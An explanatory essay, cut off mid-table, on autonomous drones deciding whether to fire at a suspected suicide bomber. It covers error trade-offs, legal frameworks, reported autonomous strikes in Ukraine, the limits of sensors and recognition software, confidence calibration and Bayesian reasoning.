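# Lethal force by autonomous weapons when the target and the effect are uncertain

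## The decision to shoot a suspected bomber

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. Cheap cameras and small computers now allow engineers to build drones that pick out targets by their appearance. Soldiers and police officers have long had to decide whether to kill a person who may be about to kill others, when nobody can be certain that he is. These drones raise the same problem in a new form. The problem is acute with a suspected suicide bomber, who may detonate the bomb before anyone can be certain he has one.

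Suppose that an armed drone is circling over a market on a warm day. A man in a heavy coat is walking towards the crowd at the stalls. He has not reacted to a shouted warning, and in a few seconds he will be among the shoppers. There is no time to send anyone to him. Whether to fire depends on four questions:

- Is he carrying a bomb?
- Will he set it off now unless someone stops him?
- Would a shot stop him?
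- Whom else would the shot harm?

Even if a suspected bomber has a bomb, he may be taking it somewhere else, or he may lose his nerve. A shot may hit him and still fail to prevent the explosion, and it may kill a bystander behind him.

Four quantities correspond to these uncertainties. The letter p stands for the probability that the man is a bomber who will detonate unless stopped, so it covers the first two questions. It can be no higher than the probability that he has a bomb. If nine in ten men who looked like this carried a bomb, and half of them would set it off unless stopped, p would be 45%. The letter s stands for the probability that a shot prevents the explosion, given that he is such a bomber. N is the expected number of bystander deaths from the explosion, and c is the expected number from the shot itself. Neither N nor c includes the man in the coat. If he is harmless, his death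 is a further loss that any rule for firing has to take into account.

### What each error costs

Leaving aside the carrier who would not have detonated, there are four combinations.

| | The drone fires | The drone holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **The man is about to detonate a bomb** | If the shot prevents the explosion, the crowd survives, apart from anyone the shot hits. If it fails, the explosion kills bystanders as well. | The bomb goes off in the crowd. |
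| **The man is harmless** | An innocent man dies, along with any bystanders the shot hits. | Nobody dies. |

Only one of the four cells is certain to involve no deaths, and nobody watching the market knows which row they are in. Holding fire is also a choice, because whoever set the conditions under which the drone fires also set the conditions under which it lets a bomber walk on. Even a rule of never firing leads to deaths, as the top right cell shows. There is a serious moral dispute about whether killing an innocent man is worse than failing to save one, but both sides have to count those deaths and decide how to weigh them.

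A wrongful shooting is also more visible than a failure to shoot a real bomber. It leaves a named victim, a recording and a weapon whose owner has to answer for it. After a bombing, most people blame the bomber, and it may never come up that a drone had the bomber in view and did not fire. An organisation that learns only from its scandals could therefore easily become too reluctant to fire, while one that has recently suffered a bombing could become too quick to fire.

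A false positive is a harmless person judged to be a bomber, and a false negative is a bomber judged harmless. With a given set of sensors and software, letting the drone act on weaker signs means it will miss fewer bombers but mistake more harmless people for bombers, and requiring stronger signs has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. The expected number of each also depends on the base rate, which is the share of bombers among the people observed. In an ordinary market, that share is so small that false positives can outnumber real bombers even if the drone rarely misjudges a harmless person.

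A false positive kills only if a person or a machine fires because of it. A police officer who gets a mistaken alert on a screen can look again before deciding whether to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes a second check only if its designers build one in, for instance by requiring a matching reading from a second sensor.

### Judging the shot afterwards

Suppose the drone fires, and the man turns out to have been wearing a back brace under his coat. Philosophers distinguish two standards for judging the shot. A fact-relative judgment depends on what was actually true, whatever anyone believed, so the shot was wrong because the man was harmless. An evidence-relative judgment depends on what the evidence supported at the time. If the signs pointed strongly enough to a bomb, the shot may have been right by this standard, and its result a terrible accident. Conversely, an operator who fires on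 a hunch and happens to hit a man with a live bomb has acted recklessly given the evidence, even though the shot was right by the fact-relative standard.

Designers can specify only how a drone responds to its sensor readings, so every firing rule they write is evidence-relative. They cannot ensure that it fires only at actual bombers. The fact-relative standard, which judges the shooting by whether the suspect was a bomber, still matters. If the drone kills a man who was not a bomber, his family can rightly say that he had done nothing to make himself liable to attack, even if they accept all the sensor readings.

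The evidence-relative standard also leaves open whose evidence counts. A market guard may know that the man sells tea there and wears that coat all year. If her knowledge never reaches the drone, the shot may look reasonable given the drone's video but indefensible given what the people who sent the drone could have learned by asking.

Some of the facts are never known. A search of the body will show whether the man had a bomb, but not whether he would have set it off in the next few seconds, and p depends on that as much as on whether he had a bomb.

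### Who selects the target

The drone over the market could be controlled in several ways. In one, software scans the video and flags the man as a probable bomber, and an operator looks at the picture and decides whether to fire. Software that proposes or ranks targets for a human decision is called a decision-support system. The operator is a "human in the loop" because a person must approve each attack. In another arrangement, the drone selects the man itself and will fire in three seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. She is then a "human on the loop", who watches and can stop the weapon. If nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene, humans are usually said to be "out of the loop".

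A drone with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system under the US Department of Defense's definition, which expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats that definition as the model of the standard view. Terms such as "on the loop" are imprecise, however. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that they are not agreed legal categories, and that the actual degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can step in before the attack. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026), for example, applies "on the loop" to a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to shoot at a target a person has already selected.

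Some governments and scholars have preferred a much narrower definition of autonomy. The British defence ministry once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood reject such definitions as unhelpful, though they also find the standard one too broad for most purposes because it includes even landmines. The broad definition is the right one for the man in the market, because it matters to him that no person picked him out, whether the mechanism that did so was crude or sophisticated.

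A commander who tells a drone in advance to look for heavy coats near crowds chooses a description, and the drone finds someone who matches it, so the commander cannot say that he picked the man out himself. A system can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target, under the provisional wording of the CCW GGE (2025), the group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains a similar point from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will come.

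The best-known reported examples of decision-support software for targeting are two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, as summarised by Hindustan Times, they generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military disputes this. It told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives, and it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

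### War and policing

The law governing a shot at a suspected bomber depends on whether it is fired in an armed conflict. If it is, international humanitarian law applies, including its principles of necessity, distinction and proportionality. Distinction means that attackers may aim at enemy fighters, and at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, but not at other civilians. Proportionality allows an attack that will probably kill bystanders, so long as those deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Outside armed conflict, the shot is an act of policing, and human rights law and the country's criminal law apply. Broadly, police may kill only to protect life from an imminent threat, and only when nothing less would stop it.

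Which of the four questions need an answer depends on whether police or an army is deciding to shoot. Police have to ask whether the man will set off a bomb now, because without that threat they have no ground to kill him, whatever group he belongs to. An army that has reliably identified him as an enemy fighter may in general attack him even while he is buying bread, so it does not have to establish what he will do next. But an army that knows only what coat he is wearing and which way he is heading is in nearly the same position as the police, because its only reason to think him a lawful target is what he seems about to do.

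It can be unclear which body of law applies, for example when soldiers keep order in an occupied town. The Geneva talks concern weapons of war, so a rule agreed there would not by itself bind a police force that bought the same drone as an army.

### What weapons select for themselves today

Most of the long-established weapons that select their own targets attack objects. Lundgren and Wood mention anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, and systems that intercept missiles. *Warfare* names the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, and observes that these machines can monitor and react far better than a human can. Automation also suits this task because an incoming rocket has a speed and path that few harmless things share, and nobody is inside it. The existing weapons that attack people without a human selecting them are landmines and sentry guns that fire at anything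 moving within an area, and both are indiscriminate.

Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have moved beyond this, though less far than some headlines suggest. Hindustan Times reports that both armies routinely use last-mile autonomy, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software stays locked on to it for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In Ukrainian trials in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A human still chooses the target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) goes further, describing drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control, but it gives no example.

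One strike is better documented. On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told the New York Times that this drone had chosen its final target itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, they transmitted no radio signals, and their onboard computers held code showing what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. This evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The intended target was most likely a propane tank, but the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. One analyst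 called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The dead were bystanders whom the software had not selected, so in the terms of the market case their deaths belong under c.

The evidence is much thinner for drones that select people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also mentions killings of this kind in 2024, next to remarks by the former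 defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but does not make clear whether he vouches for them. The tests it clearly attributes to him took place in occupied Crimea and targeted fuel storage and military equipment.

The ICRC wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that directly target humans. In November 2026 a conference of the convention's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that it gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The reported cases are also technically far from the market case. A propane tank has a characteristic shape, and the men in the Chasiv Yar story were soldiers at a contested front. In none of these accounts did a weapon pick one person out of a civilian crowd because of what he seemed about to do.

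## What sensors and recognition software can establish

Before a drone can fire at the man in the heavy coat, its software has to classify him from camera images. A sensor records an image, and a detector marks the areas that probably contain a person or a vehicle. A classifier then assigns each marked area to a class such as "truck" or "soldier", though many current networks detect and classify in a single pass. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so that the software treats them as one object. Each detection has a confidence score, and if the score passes a threshold that someone chose beforehand, the system alerts an operator or fires. Later steps can combine several frames, but they cannot recover a detail that no frame recorded.

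### What each step loses

A person filmed from the air covers very few pixels. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses a public set of infrared images taken by drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. People filled 0.09% of the image on average, and the median pedestrian fitted into a box 12 pixels wide and 19 high. At that size, a bulge that added a tenth to a man's width would be about one pixel across. A longer lens or a lower flight puts more pixels on each person but covers less of the market at once.

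A camera directly overhead records mainly a person's head and shoulders, and an awning or another person can hide even those. Dust and rain blur the picture. At night an ordinary camera may record almost nothing, so many drones carry infrared cameras, which register heat. These pick out warm bodies well, but Zhang and Su note that warm pavement and recently driven cars can closely resemble a pedestrian at low resolution. At long range the target may be only a bright spot with no defined shape, as *SCR-Guided Difficulty-Aware Optimization for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) explains.

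Bad conditions can sharply lower the score of a detector that works well on clean images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared detectors, one network scored 77.6 out of 100 on clean images. Its score fell to about 52 with a simulated out-of-focus lens, 28 with simulated random noise, and 7.9 with simulated snow. None of the five versions compared scored above 15 in snow. Simulated snow only approximates real weather, but drops this large are a good reason not to assume that a score measured on clear days will hold in bad weather.

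A drone that sends its video elsewhere for analysis usually has to compress it first, which tends to discard fine detail. Analysing the video on board avoids this loss but restricts the software to what a small computer can run. The link may also fail. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, most drones without a link fall or drift off course. A drone that can carry on alone has only its own sensors and stored data, so it would not receive a radio message from a guard at a market saying that a man sells tea there.

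Detection software still performs poorly on small targets in unfamiliar places. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage that could not have been in their training data. Drones filmed part of it in France, and cameras on the ground filmed the rest in Norway, with rain, snow and trees obscuring some targets. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type. The best average precision was nearly 30% on both the drone and the ground footage. Average precision combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, so 30% is low, though it does not mean that 30% of the detections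 were right.

The researchers then gave the detectors extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. This improved their results on images taken from the air and worsened them on images taken from the ground, and all of the detectors still struggled with small objects in aerial images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that capable systems still need training on military images. An army that trained detectors on its own footage could expect better results, at least in places similar to where it filmed. Bigger networks also did better than smaller ones, which is a disadvantage for a drone with a small onboard computer.

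Tracking software can also confuse one person with another. Suppose the man walks under an awning and another man in a dark coat comes out on the far side. If the tracker treats them as one person, everything the software has recorded about the first man, including that he ignored a shouted warning, now counts against the second. Trackers try to prevent such swaps by comparing appearance as well as position. A high detection score mainly reflects whether an object is present, so it does not guarantee that the image shows enough detail to compare. *Reliability-Consistent Appearance Modeling for RGB-Infrared Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) points out that an object detected with high confidence can still be underexposed or hard to separate from its background.

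### Why a tank is easier than a bomber

Tanks are a good class for recognition software because few other objects combine a hull, tracks and a gun turret, and people checking a training photograph can usually agree on whether it shows one. The public collection of military drone images in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) has seven classes, including soldier, tank and vehicle. Engineers can label all of these from what is visible, although even a soldier is recognisable mainly by his uniform and equipment.

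When a bomb is hidden under a coat, software can learn only the outward signs that tend to accompany it, such as bulky clothing, and harmless people show those signs too. Finding the bomb would not establish whether the man wearing it means to set it off now, because a man who has just changed his mind may look the same as one who has not. A more powerful network does not remove this difficulty, because if a bomber and a harmless man produce the same image, any network that has only the image must give them the same score.

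Training data are another obstacle. To train a network to recognize bombers, engineers would need many drone videos of real bombers shortly before an attack, along with videos of harmless people who looked similar. Real examples are scarce. Actors could wear bulky vests, but the network might then learn how actors walk or what the test site looks like. The engineers would have no large set of real cases to check for this mistake.

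The roboticist and former navy pilot Missy Cummings drew a related distinction in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that weapons could already hit fixed, well-mapped targets reliably without a pilot, but that image recognition was too unreliable for moving targets that nobody had planned for. Her evidence included a neural network that misidentified a school bus and other road vehicles when they lay in unusual positions. Networks have since improved, so her examples don't indicate current error rates. The distinction still applies to the market, where nobody has identified the man in advance.

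People also misidentify moving targets, as Cummings acknowledges. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Helicopters are large and have a distinctive shape, so they are far easier to identify than a bomb under a coat.

### Detecting explosives at a distance

An ordinary camera cannot show what is under a coat, but other sensors might. The US National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004), written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is still a useful public introduction. Standoff detection means finding explosives from far enough away that a blast would not severely harm the people or equipment being protected. The report uses suicide bombing as one of its two main scenarios because there is so little time to detect the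 bomb before it goes off.

Some of the methods the committee reviewed are meant to produce an image of the device or detect the explosive itself, while others are meant to detect traces such as vapour and particles. The committee thought X-ray imaging had good potential at 10 to 15 metres. Infrared methods had detected concealed explosives in preliminary indoor experiments but were less promising outdoors. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, pass through clothing, but moisture in the air absorbs them. Microwave images are coarse at a distance. Laser methods for detecting traces might not be sensitive enough at 10 to 30 metres.

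These distances are much shorter than the heights at which the drones in Zhang and Su's images flew. For sensors that send out radiation and measure what comes back from the explosive, the signal falls with the fourth power of distance, according to *The challenge of standoff explosives detection* (2004). Moving such a sensor from 15 metres to 60 would cut the signal to 1/256 of its strength. A small drone could instead carry a sensor close to the suspect while the people searching stayed back. The paper calls this remote detection and reserves "standoff detection" for cases where the equipment stays at a distance too. The drone's sensor would have to be light and give an answer within seconds.

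The National Research Council also warned that a method that works very well in the laboratory may work poorly in the field, where the background keeps changing. Every method produces some false positives and false negatives. The committee therefore recommended combining sensors that measure independent properties, so that a harmless object that set off one would be less likely to set off the others. Even with combined sensors, most alarms can be false when what they are meant to detect is very rare.

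Since 2004 some of this equipment has reached public places. In 2018 the Los Angeles transit authority announced that it would buy portable scanners that detect the terahertz waves people give off and show where something under the clothing blocks them. The scanners reveal an object without identifying its material, so a back brace could show up just as a bomb would. A NATO-backed programme called DEXTER used the multi-sensor approach, testing a microwave scanner together with a laser sensor in a Rome metro station in 2022. Both systems depend on people passing fairly close to the equipment, so they are not evidence that a drone could check a man across an open market.

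### What a confidence score means

Suppose that a drone's software nevertheless classifies the man as a bomber with 90% confidence. The probability that he is one can differ from 90% because of how the software produces that number.

For each class, the network calculates a raw score from the image, and a higher score means a better match with what it learned in training. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. If the raw scores are 2.2 for "bomber" and 0 for "harmless", the results before division are about 9 and 1, so "bomber" gets 9 out of 10, or 90%. Some detectors score each class separately with a similar formula, and their scores need the same caution.

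The formula makes the percentages add up to 100%, so a network with only these two classes would divide 100% between them even if the picture showed a goat. Doubling both raw scores would raise the 90% to almost 99% without changing the image or the ranking of the classes. Standard training encourages this inflation because it keeps pushing up the score of the right answer on the training images even after the network classifies nearly all of them correctly. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, note that softmax scores tend to be overconfident.

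The score also depends on the mix of examples in the training set. If half the people in it were bombers, the network's scores will reflect that proportion and be far too high in a market where almost nobody is a bomber.

Engineers check scores by comparing them with results. A system is well calibrated if, of the judgments it makes at 90% confidence, 90% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, engineers sort a large number of judgments into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct judgments, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. They then average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of all judgments:

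ECE = sum over all groups of (judgments in the group ÷ all judgments) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 judgments in three groups.

| Average confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points | 0 |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
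| **Total** | **1,000** | **705** | **70.5%** | | **ECE = 10.5 points** |

ECE averages the gaps across all the groups, but a drone that fires only at 90% confidence or more would act on the last group alone, where the gap is 15 points and one judgment in five is wrong. ECE can also be low when the software performs poorly on some kinds of people, such as men in heavy coats, if the errors for different kinds cancel out. Even perfectly calibrated software can be useless. If one person in 100,000 at the market were a bomber, software that gave every visitor a score of 0.001% would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone find the bomber.

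Engineers can often correct inflated scores after training by adjusting them to fit the true answers on a separate set of images. This changes the scores' values more than their ranking of cases, which may already have been good. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which concerns software that locates objects from a verbal description, found that its uncertainty scores ranked cases reasonably well but that their values were unreliable until calibrated. For a weapon with a fixed threshold, the values matter as much as the ranking.

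Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Zhang and Su found that the usual criterion fails for people who appear very small in an image. It divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and typically requires at least 50%. A box that is two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high scores 87% for a person 32 pixels wide and 96 high, but only 30% for a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, so the second detection counts as wrong even though the box is almost exactly in the right place.

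A common training method for improving calibration relied on this criterion and lowered the confidence of good detections. This raised one version of the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076 on the images where people stood out least from the background. Zhang and Su replaced the criterion with one based on distance, which improved calibration compared with that method and left the detector about as accurate. This is useful progress on locating people, but it concerns confidence that the box contains a person, and confidence that the person is a bomber would need a separate test.

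Such a test would require many cases with known answers. Suppose engineers check 100 people whom the software classified as bombers with 99% confidence, and they find at most one mistake. This result is consistent with good calibration, but it would also occur about one time in five if the true error rate were 3%, three times the rate that 99% confidence implies. Engineers would find it hard to collect even 100 confirmed cases of suicide bombers filmed by the same kind of drone.

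### New places, new angles and unknown objects

A model's calibration holds only in conditions like those in which engineers measured it. If the conditions of use differ from those the model was trained on, a difference called distribution shift, its accuracy can fall while its confidence stays high.

A US Air Force test shows how far a recognition program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the experimental program in December 2021. The program was first given data from a sensor looking at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said that with the second sensor it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet "confident that it was right 90 percent of the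 time". He blamed the training data.

If the 90% was the program's average stated confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 65 points, several times the gap for the worst group in the table above. But Simpson's spoken figures were rough, and Defense One did not report the number of images or how the program expressed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

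Recognition software can fail in new scenes partly because it has learned the background. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether networks could tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which forms pictures from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. A network that scored 96.8% in the kinds of scene it had trained on scored 22.8% in new ones. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both training and test images, a network still named the right model 63.3% of the time on a standard test with familiar scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. In new scenes the background misled the network, and showing it only the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

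A change of viewing angle also lowered scores sharply. Networks scored between about 71% and 89% at the angles they had trained on, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Covering more angles with the same total number of images did not help. These figures come from one researcher's study of radar images of vehicles. Its training sets were small, so more data might narrow the gap. But a drone circling a market constantly changes its viewing angle, and a network trained on actors in one square could easily learn features of the square rather than of the people in it.

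An ordinary classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on, so it mislabels any object from another class. Shaya tested a milder version of this problem, using a network trained on images of most vehicles from the test angle but of a few vehicles only from another angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network labeled 89.5% of the test images of those few vehicles as one of the other vehicles. Its accuracy on the few vehicles fell to 9%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images from the test angle. The network did fairly well on the other vehicles, so a user might think it reliable at that angle. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident, but the study measured only which label the network chose.

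Researchers have tried to make software flag kinds of objects it was not trained on. Awais and colleagues trained classifiers on radar images of two kinds of ship, then tested whether four measures of uncertainty could pick out a third kind. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect. One measure is based on how far an image is from typical examples of the known classes. For tankers in one collection of images, it reached 88 with the best of six networks, while uncertainty based on the softmax score reached only 43. But for tankers in a second collection, the distance measure fell to 48. A third measure, based on how much the answers vary when the calculation is repeated with random parts of the network switched off, stayed close to 50 almost throughout.

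A method that detects one unfamiliar class of object may miss another, and nobody can test it on every unfamiliar object it will encounter. In the market, such objects might include a musical instrument, a medical device or a baby carried under a coat.

The same study shows that a classifier can have a respectable accuracy figure and still be useless. One network, trained on one collection and tested on the other, was right 64.5% of the time because it labelled almost every ship a cargo ship, and most of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing boats. Software that labelled everyone in a market harmless would score far higher, because almost everyone there is harmless, but it would never identify a bomber.

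Stated uncertainty can also fail to distinguish good results from bad ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) found that an infrared drone detector reported much the same uncertainty whether it had located the drone well or badly. The uncertainty reported by a detector using ordinary colour images was more informative for targets of all sizes. The infrared detector's uncertainty would therefore do little to help an operator decide when to look again.

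Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images, called calibration images, to work out how many labels the software must offer to include the right one at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. For a doubtful image the answer might be "bomber or harmless". *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines the method for images taken from the air, and notes that real applications often have far fewer labelled images than the standard benchmarks. The chosen rate is an average over cases that resemble the calibration images, so it gives no assurance about one particular man, and it can fail to hold in a new city or season. Designers could still make a weapon hold fire whenever the answer includes both labels.

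Opponents may also deceive the software. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and image recognition has weaknesses that human observers do not share. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 miles per hour by putting tape on a 35 mph sign. Others stuck a paper label on an apple and got a network to classify it as an iPod. Unlike weather, an opponent can look for changes that make the software fail. A bomber has a reason to look harmless, while other people have no reason to make sure they don't resemble one. Someone might even want to make the weapon shoot at an innocent person.

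The same article describes a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on failures of this kind. If tests reveal that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for the error, but otherwise they may discover it only after the shooting. In a sales presentation in October 2020, an executive of a sensor company demonstrated software that was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, it marked a tree and a person walking across a car park as identical targets.

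### Machine recognition in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most field experience with machine-guided drones, but most of the published figures are estimates by soldiers and manufacturers. The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones were often enough for a target that had previously taken eight or nine.

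CSIS based its findings on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and defence manufacturers. The reported improvement is plausible because the guidance works without a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot, but interviews are no substitute for a controlled trial. Units may have sent guided drones on different missions from other drones, and people who make or use a new weapon may remember its successes better than its failures.

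Breaking Defense (2025) gives a lower estimate: drones with such software are three or four times as likely to hit as those without it. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the article relies on Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report. Experience with the software was also limited at the time. The article reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 such drones in 2024, roughly 0.5% of its total, and hoped to raise the share to half in 2025.

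A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the target chosen for it, not whether the choice was right. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack with a Ukrainian drone called Bumblebee. Its crew were looking for Russian drone operators in abandoned warehouses. They checked the camera image against a digital map, confirmed the building and switched control to the software. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but kept the building in view and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Neither that number nor the warehouse attack is evidence that the software can identify people, since the crew had already decided what to hit.

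The Ukrainian trials of September 2026, with their moving target, were a more demanding test of the same skill.

There is less evidence on recognition. According to CSIS, as cited by The Decoder, the software's recognition range grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The software can classify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry, and its designers also want it to spot decoys and camouflage. These ranges are of limited use without error rates, and recognising a tank at one kilometre is much easier than recognising a person. The Decoder gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for another Ukrainian system, but that system detects drones by sound.

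People who work with the technology describe similar limits. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand a situation as an operator does. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapons maker quoted by Air Force Times, considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". A suicide bomber who looks like everyone else does not meet that condition. Matviyuk's admission of a limit is more credible because he has an interest in selling such systems.

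More training data from the war should help with some of these problems. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. That could reduce the distribution shift for drones looking for soldiers and vehicles on a similar front. For identifying a bomber in a market, the relevant figure would be how often the software marks a harmless person in a civilian crowd as a target, which hit rates and recognition ranges do not measure.

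## Judging that a person is a bomber

The camera image is seldom the only reason to suspect the man in the heavy coat. He has also ignored a shouted warning, and perhaps an informant told the police this morning that someone would attack the market. A commander or a program has to combine the image, the behaviour and the report into one judgment about him, and Bayes' rule describes how to do this consistently.

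### Bayes' rule

Suppose that one in every million people who pass through the market is a bomber, and that a detector raises an alarm for 99% of bombers and 0.1% of harmless people. If a million people pass, the detector will almost certainly flag the one bomber, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. People could easily mistake the 99%, which is the share of bombers flagged, for the share of alarms that are correct, which is the figure that matters to the man in the coat.

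Bayes' rule gives that share. If b is the base rate, h the share of bombers the detector flags and f the share of harmless people it flags, then:

chance that a flagged person is a bomber = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

For the market, this is 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.000999999), or about 0.001.

Suppose the police have good intelligence that one of the next 100 men to enter by the north gate is a bomber. The detector is the same, but b is now 1 in 100. The formula becomes 0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 0.00099), so an alarm for one of these men is correct about 91% of the time.

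It is often easier to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag a bomber as a harmless person (99% divided by 0.1%). An alarm multiplies the odds that a person is a bomber by this number, called the likelihood ratio, whatever the odds were before.

| Chance that the man is a bomber before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
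|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The prior is the probability before the new evidence. In the example of the north gate, most of the certainty comes from the prior, because the intelligence raised the odds by a factor of about 10,000 and the alarm raised them by a factor of 990. An error in the intelligence therefore affects the decision directly. If an informant with a grudge made up the story, the men at the gate are ordinary shoppers, and an alarm about one of them is right about once in a thousand times. The operator still believes the figure is 91%, because the alarm gives no sign that the intelligence was false. The British soldiers who shot three members of the IRA in Gibraltar in 1988 had been briefed about a car bomb that turned out not to be there.

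Officers who doubt a report can start from a lower probability that the man is a bomber. If only one such report in ten is accurate, that probability should be about 1 in 1,000, and an alarm then raises it to about 50%. But the officers have to tell whoever sets the drone's threshold about their doubt, because a drone that receives only a place and a description can't account for it.

A prior is also much harder to check than a detector. Engineers can test a detector on an ordinary crowd and count how many harmless people it flags. But the prior depends on someone's opinion of the informant, because no one can repeat the same morning many times to see how often a report like this one is followed by an attack.

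All these figures concern whether the man is a bomber. If he might not detonate the bomb, p is lower still.

### Combining several signs

The same method works for behaviour. The figures in this table are invented, since nobody has good data on how bombers behave in markets.

| Sign | Share of bombers who show it | Share of harmless people who show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy coat on a warm day | 50% | 1% | 50 |
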